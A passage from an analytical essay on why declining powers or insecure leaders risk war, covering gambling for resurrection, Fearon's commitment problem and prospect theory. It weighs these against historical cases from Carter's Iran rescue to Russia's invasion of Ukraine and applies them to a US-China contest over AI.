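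Chiozza and Goemans found that leaders with a low risk of losing office were roughly three times as likely to start a crisis in any given year as leaders with a high risk. The average leader had about a 1 percent chance of starting one. This is the opposite of what we would expect if insecure leaders gambled on conflict to stay in power, so Chiozza and Goemans rejected that hypothesis as an explanation of why crises start. They did confirm one of its assumptions, that leaders who won a conflict were less likely to lose office afterwards.

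A leader who is in trouble but may still keep office has good reason to be careful. If he had an even chance of surviving the decline, an attack with a 20 percent chance of success would be a bad bet for him as well as for the country. A secure leader can fail and stay in office. Only a leader who is almost sure to lose office should be tempted by long odds, and such leaders may be rare. Chiozza and Goemans estimated a single trend across all levels of risk, which could hide an increase at the highest levels. They also studied who starts crises, while Downs and Rocke were explaining why leaders continue wars that are going badly.

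In their 2011 book, *Leaders and International Conflict*, Chiozza and Goemans separated leaders by how they might lose office. Leaders who feared a coup or revolution found conflict more attractive because they had little to lose, while those who expected to leave in a regular way had much to lose and little to gain. Gambling for resurrection therefore remains an explanation for a smaller group of leaders, for whom losing office often means prison or worse.

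Term limits provide another test, since a leader in a final term cannot save his job by winning a war. In *War and the Reelection Motive*, Zeigler, Pierskalla and Mazumder (2013) found that in 48 democracies with term limits, leaders in their final terms were more likely to start conflicts than those who could still run again. This agrees with the earlier finding that fear of losing office restrains leaders. The United States may be an exception, since from 1816 to 2010 presidents with political ambitions were more likely to start conflicts.

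The public may also choose leaders based on the danger it expects. *The Relationships between Political Survival and Crisis Initiation* reports that hawks are less likely than doves to lose office when a crisis looks likely, and that leaders who take over at such times tend to be more hawkish. Hawks who seem aggressive because they are secure in office may be secure partly because people expect a conflict.

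### Whose loss is it?

To tell the two explanations apart, an analyst has to find out what the leader was afraid of losing. A president who worries in private about an election or a plot against him is protecting his job, while one who worries about the country's rank, and would still do so in retirement, fits prospect theory better. Private papers can help, though few leaders write down that they are risking a war to stay in office.

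A more informative test compares a leader's decisions when his job was at risk with his decisions when it was safe. If he is gambling to save himself, he should become more careful once he has won an election or been promised immunity from prosecution. If prospect theory explains his risk-taking, he should keep taking risks until he gets used to the country's decline. He should also respond when the same options are described as gains instead of losses, whereas a leader counting votes would respond only if the new description changed what voters thought.

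Eisenhower was re-elected in 1956, and the Constitution barred him from a third term. Because he had no job to save, his restraint during the missile gap scare is weak evidence about whether leaders gamble for resurrection. It is also weak evidence against prospect theory, because he doubted that the gap existed, though many of his advisers feared it.

A leader may also see losing office as a loss in the psychological sense. Dutch members of parliament seemed to measure their position by votes more than by policy. But if the only outcomes are keeping the job and losing it, prospect theory and ordinary calculation lead to the same choice. Decision weights rise with probability, so under both, the leader chooses the option with the smaller chance of losing office. The two can differ only when there are outcomes in between, such as staying on with less power.

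### Would anyone punish a leader for losing the AI lead?

An American president could lose votes if China took the lead in AI, but there is little direct evidence of how many. There seems to be no published poll on whether people would vote against a president for this reason. In a 2025 Gallup survey, about four in five American adults wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. This suggests winning the race is not most voters' first concern, but they could still blame whoever was in charge when the country fell behind.

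The best precedent is the missile gap. Eisenhower's popularity fell after Sputnik, and Kennedy campaigned on the supposed Soviet lead. Richard Nixon, Eisenhower's vice-president, then lost the 1960 election by about 0.2 percentage points of the popular vote. Almost any issue could have decided such a close race, so historians cannot say that the missile gap did. But the example shows that an opposition party can turn a rival's supposed technological lead into an election issue, and that voters may punish the president's party when he is no longer running.

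The two main American parties largely agree that the country must not lose to China in AI, so either could attack the other for losing. But voters may not notice a loss, because different measures give different results and the gap changes by months. If so, a president might have a 45 percent chance of surviving the loss instead of 5 percent, and the 20 percent gamble would no longer help him.

Donald Trump, the president in December 2026, cannot be elected again, although he may care about his party's next candidate or his reputation. Gambling for resurrection better describes a first-term president who is far behind in the polls a few months before an election, when a Chinese breakthrough has just become front-page news. Even that president might hold back if the gamble could lead to nuclear war, since he could lose his life as well as his job.

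The people who could remove Xi Jinping are senior members of the Communist Party and the armed forces, and there is no reliable public evidence of whether they would punish him for China staying behind the United States. Critics could judge him by the government's goal of leading in AI by 2030, but the party could declare success by choosing its own measures. Xi has led the party since 2012, and China abolished the limit on presidential terms in 2018. If his position is as strong as it looks, he could probably survive second place and would have little reason to gamble for his job. But Chiozza and Goemans found that secure leaders started more crises, and that crises became more likely the longer a leader had been in office.

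Communist leaders have had very different fates after failure. Mao Zedong remained party chairman after the Great Leap Forward, a crash industrial programme that contributed to a famine in which tens of millions of people died. Soviet leaders removed Khrushchev in 1964, two years after the Cuban missile crisis, and accused him of "harebrained schemes", but he lived out his life on a pension. In China, Hua Guofeng gave up the leadership around 1980 and stayed on the party's Central Committee for another two decades, while Zhao Ziyang lost his post in 1989 and spent the rest of his life under house arrest. A Chinese leader who believed that domestic rivals were preparing to use the AI race against him, and who expected Zhao's treatment or worse, would have much more reason to gamble than one who expected to be treated like Hua after accepting second place.

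## The rational case for war by a declining power

A leader who is safe in office and weighs the odds correctly can still have good reason to attack a rising rival. Levy set out this motive in 1987 in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*. He expected it to be strongest when leaders thought their state was declining quickly, would end up far behind, would probably have to fight later, and could still win now with acceptable losses. This motive does not require a bias, although Levy also cited Kahneman and Tversky's work in his footnotes as a second possible influence.

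### Why a rising state's promises fail

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states that know war is costly still fight instead of settling their disputes. He imagined two states dividing $100. If they fight, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole sum, so fighting is worth $30 to each on average. Any split that gives both of them more than $30 is better for both than war. An explanation of war between rational states therefore has to include why they missed such a bargain.

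Secret information is one possible reason states fight instead of settling. If each state is sure that it would win, each thinks fighting is worth $80, and no split can satisfy both. They could compare what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength, and revealing a real advantage can destroy it. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Japan could not just tell Russia how good its forces were, because Russia would not have believed it, and explaining its plans would have made them less likely to work. A government with a powerful unreleased AI model would have the same difficulty.

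A rational war can also come from a commitment problem, in which a rising state cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength. The declining state might accept a fair division today if it could trust the rising state to respect it. But the rising state will be able to demand more once it is stronger, and no court can enforce a promise not to. The declining state may then prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning. It may do so even if it never expects the rival to attack, because it fears having to accept worse peace terms later.

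Fearon's example is Austria-Hungary in 1914, whose leaders feared that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans and destabilise their empire. Russia might have liked to promise restraint to avoid an attack, but nobody could have enforced the promise. Fearon thinks this problem made Germany, Austria's ally, much more willing to risk a war, though he does not think it produced the war by itself.

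### When an attack pays

A simplified version of Fearon's model shows when a rational state would attack. Suppose two states compete for a prize worth 1 a year, and each year counts for 90 percent as much as the year before, so the prize is worth 10 in total. The declining state has a 60 percent chance of winning a war now, but only a 20 percent chance from next year on. The winner keeps the prize permanently, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by c.

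1. Fighting now is worth 6 − c to the declining state.
2. If it waits, the most its rival can give it this year is the whole prize, worth 1.
3. Next year, fighting will be worth only 2 − c. If c is more than 2, that is less than nothing, so the declining state will accept any terms and the rival can take everything.
4. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1, and the state should attack if c is below 5.

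Fearon's published formula would put this limit at 32, because it lets the rising state demand more than the whole prize.

If war costs each side 3, it is worth 3 to the declining state and 1 to its rival. Both would do better with a permanent equal division, which would give each of them 5. But the rival would have no reason to keep dividing the prize equally next year, when the declining state could no longer gain by fighting.

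The rival could avoid the war by paying enough at once. The declining state needs 3 and this year's prize covers only 1, so the rival would have to borrow 2. It would do better by borrowing, with 7 left compared with 1 from fighting. *Preventive war and sovereign debt* adds a bond market to the standard model because war can come when there are too few resources to compensate the declining state. Fearon points to another solution, in which the rising state gives up some of the sources of its new strength. European powers did something similar when they expanded their own territory and then let rivals make compensating gains.

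The limit of 5 also assumes that the rising state dictates the terms. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, lets the declining state make the offers. The declining state then has to leave its rival only what the rival could get by fighting, and it keeps everything the two save by staying at peace. With the same numbers, waiting is worth up to 2.8 + 0.9c, and the state should attack only if c is below about 1.7. Powell's general rule is that bargaining breaks down when power shifts in one step by more than the two sides would save by not fighting. A slow decline is therefore less dangerous than a sudden one of the same size, because the states can adjust their bargain a little at a time.

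Impatience makes an attack less likely. If each year counted for only 80 percent as much as the one before, and the rising state again dictated the terms, the declining state would attack only if c were below 2. At 50 percent it would not attack, however small c was. In *Preventive War*, a later overview, Levy notes that democratic leaders may have short time horizons, because they face the political consequences of a war now and can leave those of decline to their successors. He also cites evidence that people discount future losses less than future gains, which would make a distant decline weigh more heavily.

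In the model, one victory settles the contest permanently, but Levy warns that a strike may not be worth the risk if the rival can rebuild within a few years, as a country that lost data centres might. The losses from a nuclear war would presumably far exceed half the value of anything a state hoped to gain from leading in AI. Losses that large are enough to explain why Truman and Eisenhower rejected preventive war, without considering how they framed the decision.

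The argument so far treats the rival's rise as given, but governments often choose whether to build the weapons that would shift power, and *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War* examines this choice. If rivals could see the decision clearly, a state would expect an attack and would not build, so peace would last. If it could build in secret, it might be tempted to finish the weapons before others could respond, and they might strike without clear evidence. The more effective such strikes are, the more likely they are to hit a state that was not building anything. American leaders justified the 2003 invasion of Iraq mainly by the threat of a nuclear capability, but Iraq turned out to have no active weapons programme. Large AI projects may also be hard to verify from outside. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an online essay, applies Fearon's argument to them and argues that there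 is a significant risk of war before any state develops superintelligence.

### Adding the fear of loss

Prospect theory changes the result only slightly. Suppose the declining state's leaders measure gains and losses from what they hold now, a 60 percent share of the prize, which would be worth 6 if they could keep it for good. When war costs more than 2, waiting means a certain loss of 5. With the 1992 values for curvature and probability weights, the leaders would attack if war cost less than about 5.4, while a government that went by expected value would attack if it cost less than 5. The 2025 averages give almost the same answer.

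The effect is small partly because, at a cost of 5, even victory leaves the state one point below where it started. Defeat leaves it 11 points below. If victory returned the state exactly to its starting position of 6, its leaders would accept an average loss of about 5.8. The effect is also small because probability weighting hardly changes a 40 percent chance of defeat, whereas it made the likely failures in the earlier examples seem much less likely.

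Prospect theory makes a larger difference when leaders have already accepted the decline. If they measure gains and losses from 1, the value of waiting, they would attack only if the war cost less than about 2.3.

| How the government decides | It attacks if war costs less than |
|---|---|
| By expected value, if the rival dictates terms | 5.0 |
| By prospect theory, measuring from its old position | 5.4 |
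| By prospect theory, having accepted the decline | 2.3 |
| By expected value, if it can dictate terms itself | 1.7 |

In this example, a feeling of loss adds less than half a point to the cost a state will bear, while acceptance removes more than half of it. Bargaining strength has a larger effect than either. An outside observer would struggle to measure any of these costs to the nearest point.

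Powell also shows that a taste for risk does not explain war by itself. Two governments that wanted to gamble could draw lots with the same odds as a war and avoid the fighting. One might object that the loser would refuse to hand over the prize, but that is again a commitment problem. Prospect theory can help explain why leaders want to gamble, but something else has to explain why they cannot find a less destructive gamble than war.

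### What declining states have done

Dale Copeland's *The Origins of Major War* (2000) builds a general theory from the logic of fighting now to avoid worse terms later. He argues that the strongest military powers are the ones that start major wars, when they believe their decline will be deep and inevitable. In Levy's summary of the argument, a declining state is more dangerous when there are only two great powers, because it cannot easily find allies against its rival and has less reason to worry that a third power will take advantage after the war. The AI contest between the United States and China is close to this two-power case, since no other country has comparable models.

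Most declining states have not attacked. Britain let the United States overtake it at the end of the nineteenth century, and the United States did not use force to stop the Soviet Union or China from getting nuclear weapons. According to Military Strategy Magazine, declining states have usually responded by buying more weapons, conscripting more soldiers and investing in better technology. *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992) claimed that no democracy had ever started a preventive war. Levy considers this an exaggeration, though he finds it plausible that democracies are more constrained. He also cannot think of any war for which the preventive motive alone was sufficient.

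How long leaders expect a shift in power to last seems to affect whether they go to war over it. When Germany sent troops into the demilitarised Rhineland in 1936, Britain and France could have fought while Germany was still weak. Levy reports that British leaders expected Germany's gain in power to be temporary, which made appeasement look sensible. The political scientist Scott Silverstone adds that they feared even a successful war would leave an unstable order. Leaders who expect a rival's AI lead to fade have a similar reason to wait.

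Statistical evidence supports the idea that expected decline makes war more likely. Leaders act on the power they expect states to have, but the usual data record only current power, so *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015) uses a forecast of each state's future power. It finds that when a state's expected chance of winning a future war rises, other states become more likely to start a war against it. This is good evidence for the preventive motive, but it does not show whether leaders acted from rational calculation or loss aversion, because both would produce the same pattern.

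Such tests may also miss sudden changes. Levy notes that the standard indicators, such as troop numbers and economic output, do not adequately capture Russia's completion of the Trans-Siberian Railway or Iraq's nuclear programme. They would not capture a breakthrough in AI either.

### How to tell the explanations apart

If leaders attacked even though they expected war to leave their country worse off than waiting, that would count against the rational explanation, unless they were gambling to save their own jobs. To show this, historians would need records of the odds and costs the leaders expected. The best cases to examine are those in which victory promised to restore everything, because prospect theory predicts the clearest departures from calculation there. In the costly war above, the theories disagree only when c is between 5 and 5.4, and historians could not estimate c that precisely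 from archives.

If states decide rationally, those facing the same shift in power should behave alike, however long they have known about it. Prospect theory predicts that a government that has had years to accept its decline will be much more restrained than one that has just discovered it. Years of warning also give a government time to rearm or find allies, which could make restraint rational, so the comparison would have to account for this.

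A rational government should become steadily more willing to attack as decline becomes more likely, while prospect theory's certainty effect predicts a sharp jump in willingness once decline seems certain. Evidence that leaders repeatedly held back while they had some hope of avoiding decline, then attacked as soon as they lost it, would favour prospect theory if the military odds had not changed.

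The explanations also differ over settlements that do not depend on trust, such as a payment made in advance. On the earlier scale, where failure leaves the state at −100 and success at 0, an attack with a 30 percent chance of success has an expected result of −70. A rational government would accept any guaranteed settlement better than that. A government that chose according to the 1992 values would refuse anything worse than about −55. Fearon's theory can explain why a state rejects a settlement it does not trust the rival to honor, but not why it would reject a guaranteed one between −70 and −55.

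In an experiment reported in *Rising Power on the Mind*, Tingley gave 1,372 Americans a story about an island that the United States shared with another country, which was growing stronger and wanted a small part of the American territory. People were more likely to reject the proposal, and so accept conflict, when they read that the other country would become much more powerful rather than slightly more powerful, as the theory of commitment problems predicts.

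But when participants read that the two countries would publicly agree to the new division, the size of the power shift stopped mattering. Nothing in the story enforced the agreement, so a rational player should have ignored it. If governments react the same way, a public pledge could calm a declining state more than Fearon's model predicts. However, governments may react differently, because they could permanently lose their position by trusting a real rival, whereas members of the public risk nothing by trusting an imaginary country.

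Tingley then gave 1,388 other people a story in which the United States was the country that had become stronger. Support for taking more land was lower than support for resisting had been in the first story, and most people were content to leave the division alone, even though the story said that many Americans were unhappy with it. When Tingley removed that detail in a separate test, support for taking land disappeared. The difference in support between the two stories fits both loss aversion and the tendency to see other countries' strength as threatening and one's own as harmless.

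The result also complicates the rational explanation, because a declining state has good reason to attack only if its rival will exploit its greater strength. A government that overestimates how much a stronger rival would demand could start a war over a commitment problem that scarcely exists. Still, public opinion in a stronger country may change once that country has something to gain, and its leaders can shape public opinion.

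Frames could also change how well threats work. *A Cognitive Theory of Deterrence* (Berejikian, 2002) takes three standard games about deterrence, the use of threats to discourage an action, and replaces the rational players with players who follow prospect theory. The incentives stay the same, but deterrence succeeds and fails under different conditions from those strategists usually assume.

A state trying to recover a loss should be harder to deter than a contented one. To see by how much, suppose a state is considering a challenge to its rival, and would gain 50 points if the rival gave in and lose 50 if it fought back. The table shows how likely retaliation must seem before the state holds back, using the 1992 values for the two rows based on prospect theory.

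| How the challenger judges | Chance of retaliation needed to deter it |
|---|---|
| By expected value | 50% |
| Content with its present position | 21% |
| Feels that it has already lost 50 points, which success would restore | 64% |

A calculating government would respond to the same warning in the same way whatever it thought it had lost, unless the loss had also changed what it stood to gain. Failed threats are therefore useful cases for studying the influence of prospect theory, especially where the challenger knew that its rival would probably fight.

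## Crises explained by leaders' sense of loss

To explain a leader's gamble with prospect theory, a historian has to find out what the leader regarded as normal, using evidence other than the decision itself. The historian also has to know which options the leader considered and whether he took a bigger risk than he would have if he had felt secure. Judging the risk is especially hard because scholars disagree about what makes one option riskier than another.

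### What makes an option risky

McDermott measures risk by the distance between an option's best and worst results, so a bet that could win $50 or lose $100 is riskier than one that could win $5 or lose $10. Officials more often use "risky" to mean that a plan could end in disaster. Adding a chance of a much better result to a plan makes it riskier by McDermott's definition but no more dangerous. Her measure also leaves out probabilities, so a strike ranks the same whether it would fail once in 100 attempts or 99 times.

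O'Neill (1998), in *Risk Aversion in International Relations Theory*, raises a deeper problem with applying the economic concept of risk aversion to foreign policy. Economists call people risk-averse if they prefer the average result of a gamble to the gamble itself. Calculating an average requires a scale on which equal steps mean the same thing, as with dollars. Foreign policy decisions mix alliances, territory, prestige and support at home, and nobody has such a scale for the mixture.

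The choice of scale can even change whether a person counts as risk-seeking or risk-averse. In a version of O'Neill's example with round numbers, an investor has $10,000 and an even chance of earning either 20 percent a year or nothing for ten years. She would give up this gamble only for a guaranteed return of at least 12 percent a year. Measured in interest rates, she is risk-seeking, because she demands more than the gamble's average of 10 percent. Measured in dollars, she is risk-averse, because 12 percent would leave her with about $31,000, while the gamble would leave her with about $36,000 on average.

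Whether an attack by a declining state seems too risky also depends on how historians score the decline. If one historian scores it at −60, an attack with a 70 percent chance of failure has a worse expected value than accepting the decline, but if another scores it at −80, the attack has the better expected value.

O'Neill's solution is to compare decision-makers with each other. If two leaders face similar possible outcomes and one needs better odds before he will gamble, he is the more cautious of the two, whatever scale is used to measure the outcomes. A historian can therefore say that Britain was more willing to take risks over Suez than the United States was, but not that Britain was risk-seeking in absolute terms.

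### Carter and the hostages in Iran

In November 1979, Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran, and Iran held 53 Americans hostage. The following April, President Carter sent a military team to rescue them. The plan needed six helicopters, but only five reached the desert meeting point in working order. The team turned back, and eight servicemen died when a helicopter struck a transport plane.

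There is good evidence that Carter felt he was losing. In late March, 60 percent of Americans thought he was too soft on Iran. He had just lost the New York and Connecticut primaries to Edward Kennedy, and Ronald Reagan had overtaken him in the election polls. McDermott argues that Carter never accepted the hostages' captivity as the new status quo and kept comparing his situation with the one before the embassy fell.

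Carter's administration considered five options. The table lists them from least to most risky, as his advisers ranked them, according to a White House aide.

| Option | Best result | Worst result |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for Iran's politics to settle | Iran frees the hostages in its own time | Carter looks weak |
| Diplomatic and economic sanctions | Iran frees them somewhat sooner | Iran harms them in retaliation |
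| Rescue mission | All free at once, and Carter a hero | Deaths, more hostages, a wider conflict |
| Mining Iran's harbours | Iran eventually gives in | A wider conflict that draws in the Soviet Union |
| All-out attack | Satisfies public anger | The same, and more likely |

McDermott calls the rescue the riskiest of Carter's five options, because its worst results were about as bad as those of mining the harbours and its best result was far better than that of any other option. Carter's advisers ranked it in the middle, and he rejected two options that he thought more dangerous. The case therefore supports prospect theory under McDermott's definition of risk and is ambiguous under the advisers'.

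She also judges that continuing with sanctions and negotiation had a higher expected value than the rescue attempt. Part of her evidence is that the hostages eventually came home essentially unharmed, which Carter could not have known. Charles Beckwith, who led the rescue force, had put the chance of success at zero when planning began, but Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, recalled that confidence grew as the planners solved problems. Even after the mission failed, Carter insisted that the plan had been sound. If he believed this, he may have chosen the option he thought was best on average, in which case his error was being too optimistic about the mission.

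The timing of Carter's rescue attempt does not match the idea that a leader is most dangerous just after a loss. He was already losing in November, yet he tried talks and sanctions for five months. He decided on the rescue in April, after a deal to transfer the hostages to the Iranian government had collapsed. The decision fits the certainty effect, because a long captivity now looked almost certain. It also fits ordinary calculation, because talks had failed, the plan was ready, and the nights would soon be too short for the helicopters to operate in darkness.

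Carter's secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, wanted to wait, and he resigned over the raid. McDermott places him closer to the domain of gains because he cared most about lives and no hostage had died. Comparing the two men tests prospect theory better than Carter's choice alone, because both faced the same facts. But Vance also expected the raid to kill hostages even if it succeeded, and he thought Iran could seize other Americans, so he would have opposed it whatever his reference point.

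Domestic politics is another possible explanation for Carter's attempt to rescue the hostages in Iran. His chief of staff, Hamilton Jordan, wrote that a successful rescue would prove to opponents that Carter was not indecisive. Brzezinski, however, recalled that nobody ever explicitly discussed with him how the options would affect domestic politics. Carter was behind in the polls, which gave him a personal reason to gamble, though he could still have won the election without a rescue.

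McDermott also compares Carter's decisions about the exiled Shah of Iran at different times. In January 1979, when she places Carter in a domain of gains, he refused to let the Shah live in the United States. In October, when she places him in a domain of losses, he admitted the Shah for medical treatment despite the danger to Americans in Tehran, but by then he had also learned how ill the Shah was. After the embassy fell, Carter pressed the Shah to leave. McDermott treats this as a further risk, although she treats the January decision to keep him out as caution.

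### The Suez crisis

In July 1956, President Nasser of Egypt nationalised the British- and French-controlled company that ran the Suez Canal. The British prime minister, Anthony Eden, and the French premier, Guy Mollet, wanted to regain control. Eden compared Nasser to Hitler, and Mollet feared that a success for Nasser would encourage the rebels in French Algeria. In McDermott's account, neither accepted the new situation, and both saw a loss that would grow unless Nasser fell. They rejected compromises that would have left Egypt in charge and secretly joined Israel in planning a war against Egypt, which Israel attacked in October.

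President Eisenhower could join his British and French allies or press them to accept the nationalisation of the Suez Canal. He refused them oil and loans until they withdrew their troops. McDermott places him firmly in the domain of gains. Congress had supported his position in 79 percent of votes during his first term, and he won 41 states in the election held during the crisis.

Eisenhower's caution in the Suez crisis is weak evidence for prospect theory, because almost any theory would predict it. The United States had little money in the canal company and depended less on Middle Eastern oil, and Eisenhower feared that a war would bring in the Soviet Union. McDermott concedes that the theory may add nothing when a contented leader picks the option with the greatest expected value. Eisenhower's reasoning also bears on preventive war, since he wrote to a friend that Britain and France were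 probably right to see Nasser as their worst enemy in the region, but that fear of the future did not justify force.

Eden and Mollet took a greater risk, but they may have underestimated it. The American embassy in London reported in September that the British seemed to have convinced themselves that a campaign would be quick and easy. Eden also expected American support, partly because Eisenhower's secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, had told him that Nasser must be made to "disgorge" the canal. With those expectations, even a leader who was not desperate could have found an attack attractive.

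In November, Harold Macmillan, who would soon succeed Eden, described Britain's choice to an American diplomat. Britain could withdraw with nothing to show for the war, a humiliation that he thought would bring down the government. Or it could resume fighting and seize the whole canal, at the risk of a Soviet intervention and a third world war. This is close to the textbook choice between a certain loss and a gamble, and the British government took the certain loss. The last British troops left in December.

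Britain's retreat from Suez in 1956 counts against the simple claim that leaders facing losses will gamble. American pressure explains much of the retreat, since Britain was short of oil and its currency was falling. Prospect theory can also explain it, because the theory holds that people give too much weight to a small chance of catastrophe. But the theory could also have explained a decision to fight on, so the retreat does not help to confirm it.

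### The Cuban missile crisis

In 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba, and in October American spy planes found them. Haas (2001), in *Prospect Theory and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, compared prospect theory with expected utility theory as explanations of both sides' decisions. He used newly released American and Soviet records to estimate the benefits, costs and chances of success that the leaders expected, as a baseline for judging whether they took more risk than a leader maximizing expected utility would.

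Haas found that both Kennedy and Khrushchev were in the domain of losses during the Cuban missile crisis, at home and abroad. Khrushchev had reason to feel he was losing ground, since the United States had far more missiles, including some in Turkey, and had backed an invasion of Cuba the year before. But putting missiles in Cuba was also a cheap way to threaten American cities with weapons he already had. A leader who expected to install them unnoticed could have made the same choice by weighing the risks and benefits.

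The decisions of 27 October are the most dangerous ones Haas studied. Khrushchev had publicly offered to remove his missiles if the United States removed its own from Turkey. A Turkish review of the field, Öztürk (2021), in *Beklenti Teorisinin Dış Politikadaki Uygulamaları Üzerine Bir Değerlendirme*, tabulates Kennedy's options from Haas's article:

- accept the offer, which might solve the problem with little risk beyond losing the missiles in Turkey
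- refuse and attack Cuba at once, which was very risky and would damage the NATO alliance
- threaten an attack in order to get better terms, which was fairly risky but could restore the old position and bring an extra gain

Kennedy made the threat. Öztürk calls this the riskiest choice, although the table rates an immediate attack as more dangerous. The threat was also less of a gamble than it looked, because that evening Kennedy's brother Robert privately assured the Soviet ambassador that the missiles would leave Turkey within months. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, revealed decades later that Kennedy had also prepared a way to accept the trade in public if Khrushchev held out. Kennedy was therefore willing to make a concession to avoid war, as long as few people knew. According to Öztürk, Haas himself acknowledged that Kennedy's response to the discovery of the missiles did not fully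 support the idea that losing makes leaders take excessive risks.

The next day Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. He had tried to escape from an inferior position, but he accepted a public defeat that left him little better off because the alternative might have been nuclear war. Like Eden in 1956, he gambled when facing losses and retreated when he saw how large the danger was.

Rational models can also explain how the Cuban missile crisis became so dangerous. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2019), in *'We Haven't Got But One More Day'*, model it as a game of chicken in which each side raises the risk of disaster step by step to make the other give way. They calculate, using figures from historical accounts, that the probability of nuclear war reached 60 percent, and they argue that both sides lost control of the risk. The result depends on those figures, but it shows that a crisis can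 become this dangerous even if leaders are not risk-seeking. Game theory has not settled the matter either. Zagare (2014) surveyed the game-theoretic explanations published by then and judged them all incomplete or deficient.

Another psychological explanation competes with prospect theory here. *Rationality at the Brink*, a 1978 article on failures of deterrence, starts from Kennedy's conflicting aims of avoiding a loss of prestige and avoiding war. Under uncertainty, people tend to suppress such a conflict and persuade themselves that a single policy serves both aims. A leader who does this may stand firm because he has convinced himself that firmness is the safest course, and he would not feel that he was gambling.

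### Japan and the persistence of great powers

Taliaferro argues that leaders of great powers compare their position with the one they expect to hold, and keep investing in failing interventions when they fall short of it. His main example in Öztürk's review is Japan in 1940 and 1941. Japanese leaders expected to create a new order in East Asia under their control, and thought their international reputation depended on it. They therefore saw themselves as losing, although Japan was a major power that still held much of China. They put more resources into the war there, expanded into South-East Asia to cut off supplies to the Chinese government, and finally went to war with the United States.

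Japanese records show that leaders described the decision in terms close to those of prospect theory. In September 1941 the head of the naval staff, Osami Nagano, compared Japan to a patient who would slowly weaken without an operation but might be saved by a dangerous one. Japan's leaders knew that the United States had a much larger economy, and few of them expected to win a long war.

The facts also fit the rational case for preventive war. The United States had cut off Japan's oil that summer, and Japan had stocks for roughly two years, or less if it fought. American shipyards were building a navy that Japan could not match. If war was coming anyway, 1941 was the best time to fight it. This reasoning explains the date of the attack better than it explains why Japan refused to leave China, which might have restored the oil. Taliaferro's theory better explains that refusal, although Japan's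 army also had its own reasons to continue the war, which gave it power.

Öztürk doubts that historians can tell a leader's expectations apart from his wish to restore the old position. In a similar study, Niv-Solomon examines why Israeli prime minister Ehud Olmert answered a raid by the armed group Hezbollah in July 2006 with a large military campaign instead of diplomacy or a limited strike. Niv-Solomon attributes the choice to Olmert's hope for lasting peace on the border. But Olmert also had to recover the security that Israel had just lost. Showing that his hope made the difference would require evidence that he kept taking risks after the old situation had returned.

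### Russia's invasion of Ukraine

Writers have applied prospect theory to Russia's invasion of Ukraine since the day after it began, when Soodavar's *The Psychology Behind the Kremlin's War in Ukraine* (2022) used loss aversion to make sense of it. Costanzo's *Risk, Reward, and Ruin* describes the puzzle that such studies try to solve. President Vladimir Putin had a reputation for taking carefully limited risks in Georgia, Crimea and Syria, but the attack of February 2022 was far larger.

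Evidence from before the invasion suggests that Putin regarded Ukraine as something Russia was losing. In July 2021 he published an essay describing Russians and Ukrainians as one people whom outside powers had divided. Ukraine, meanwhile, was building closer ties with NATO. In February 2022 he tried to take the capital, though he could have kept his troops at the border and bargained, or sent them only into the eastern regions where Russia already backed separatists.

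Putin may not have seen the invasion of Ukraine as a gamble, which complicates an explanation based on loss. The website 19FortyFive (2022) argued that he probably saw it as low-risk and high-reward, and American officials also expected Kyiv to fall quickly. A leader who expected an easy victory might have invaded on expected value alone. An opinion article in Crikey, an Australian news site, argued that Putin's strategic position was strongest the day before the attack, when he was close to winning concessions by threat alone. If so, he was in the domain of gains, where prospect theory predicts caution.

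Crimea raises the same doubt. *Loss Aversion, Neo-imperial Frames and Territorial Expansion* (Marandici 2022) traces how Putin's view of events in Ukraine shifted between gains and losses in the months before Russia annexed the peninsula in 2014. When he saw losses, he took more risk, and a pro-empire faction among his staff influenced him. Following one leader through several turning points is a good method because his personality stays the same. But the faction's influence could explain the annexation without any change in his attitude to risk. Marandici treats Crimea as an example of accepting risk, whereas Costanzo counts it among the operations in which Putin kept risk under control.

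Demir, in *When Identity Becomes Strategy*, emphasizes the stories that Russian elites told about their country and their sense of its identity. These could have set the reference point, since losing influence over Ukraine is more painful for someone who sees Ukraine as part of Russia. They could also have made Ukraine so valuable to Putin that even a poor chance of taking it justified the attempt, in which case he need not have been risk-seeking.

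One domestic explanation is that Putin went to war to raise his popularity. *Cognitive Biases* reports polling by Russia's Levada Center that put his approval at 59 percent in May 2021, its lowest for a decade, and 83 percent in August 2022. His approval had also risen sharply after he took Crimea, so he could have expected a war to help him at home. But with 59 percent approval and no serious opponent, he had little need to gamble on a war to keep his job.

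Prospect theory explains Russia's later decisions more convincingly. By the autumn of 2022 Russia had failed to take Kyiv and was losing ground. Putin called up 300,000 reservists and claimed four more Ukrainian regions as Russian territory, although his forces did not fully control any of them. Small Wars Journal's *Putin's Obsession with Ukraine* (2026) put Russian casualties above 1.2 million by April 2026, with the war ongoing. By that stage he knew the war was costly and could no longer have thought it a safe bet. A leader who measured losses from Russia's position before the invasion would see peace without victory as a certain loss. But defeat could also be dangerous for Putin personally because he had started the war, and he may have believed that Ukraine would use a ceasefire to rearm.

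### Choosing the cases

O'Neill noticed that most of the decisions scholars had called risky were ones that leaders later regretted. He wrote that a historian might study Kennedy's failed invasion at the Bay of Pigs and ignore the successful blockade of Cuba. Haas has since studied the missile crisis, but this bias toward failures remains a problem because a failed plan looks more reckless in hindsight than it did beforehand. If one more helicopter had worked and the rest of the plan had succeeded, the Iran raid might now be famous as bold and well judged.

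Studying only leaders who gambled also cannot show that a sense of loss caused them to gamble. Suppose 80 leaders felt they were losing and 20 did not, and a quarter of each group gambled. A historian who studied only the gamblers would find 20 leaders who felt they were losing and five who did not. That would look like strong support for prospect theory, although a sense of loss made no difference in this example. The historian would also need to study the 60 leaders who felt they were losing but did not gamble, and there are fewer books about such cases.

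McDermott guarded against this by choosing two decisions made from a position of loss and two from a position of gain, covering one Republican and one Democratic president. But she says they interested her because the presidents' behaviour looked anomalous, and four cases picked for that reason cannot show how often the pattern holds.

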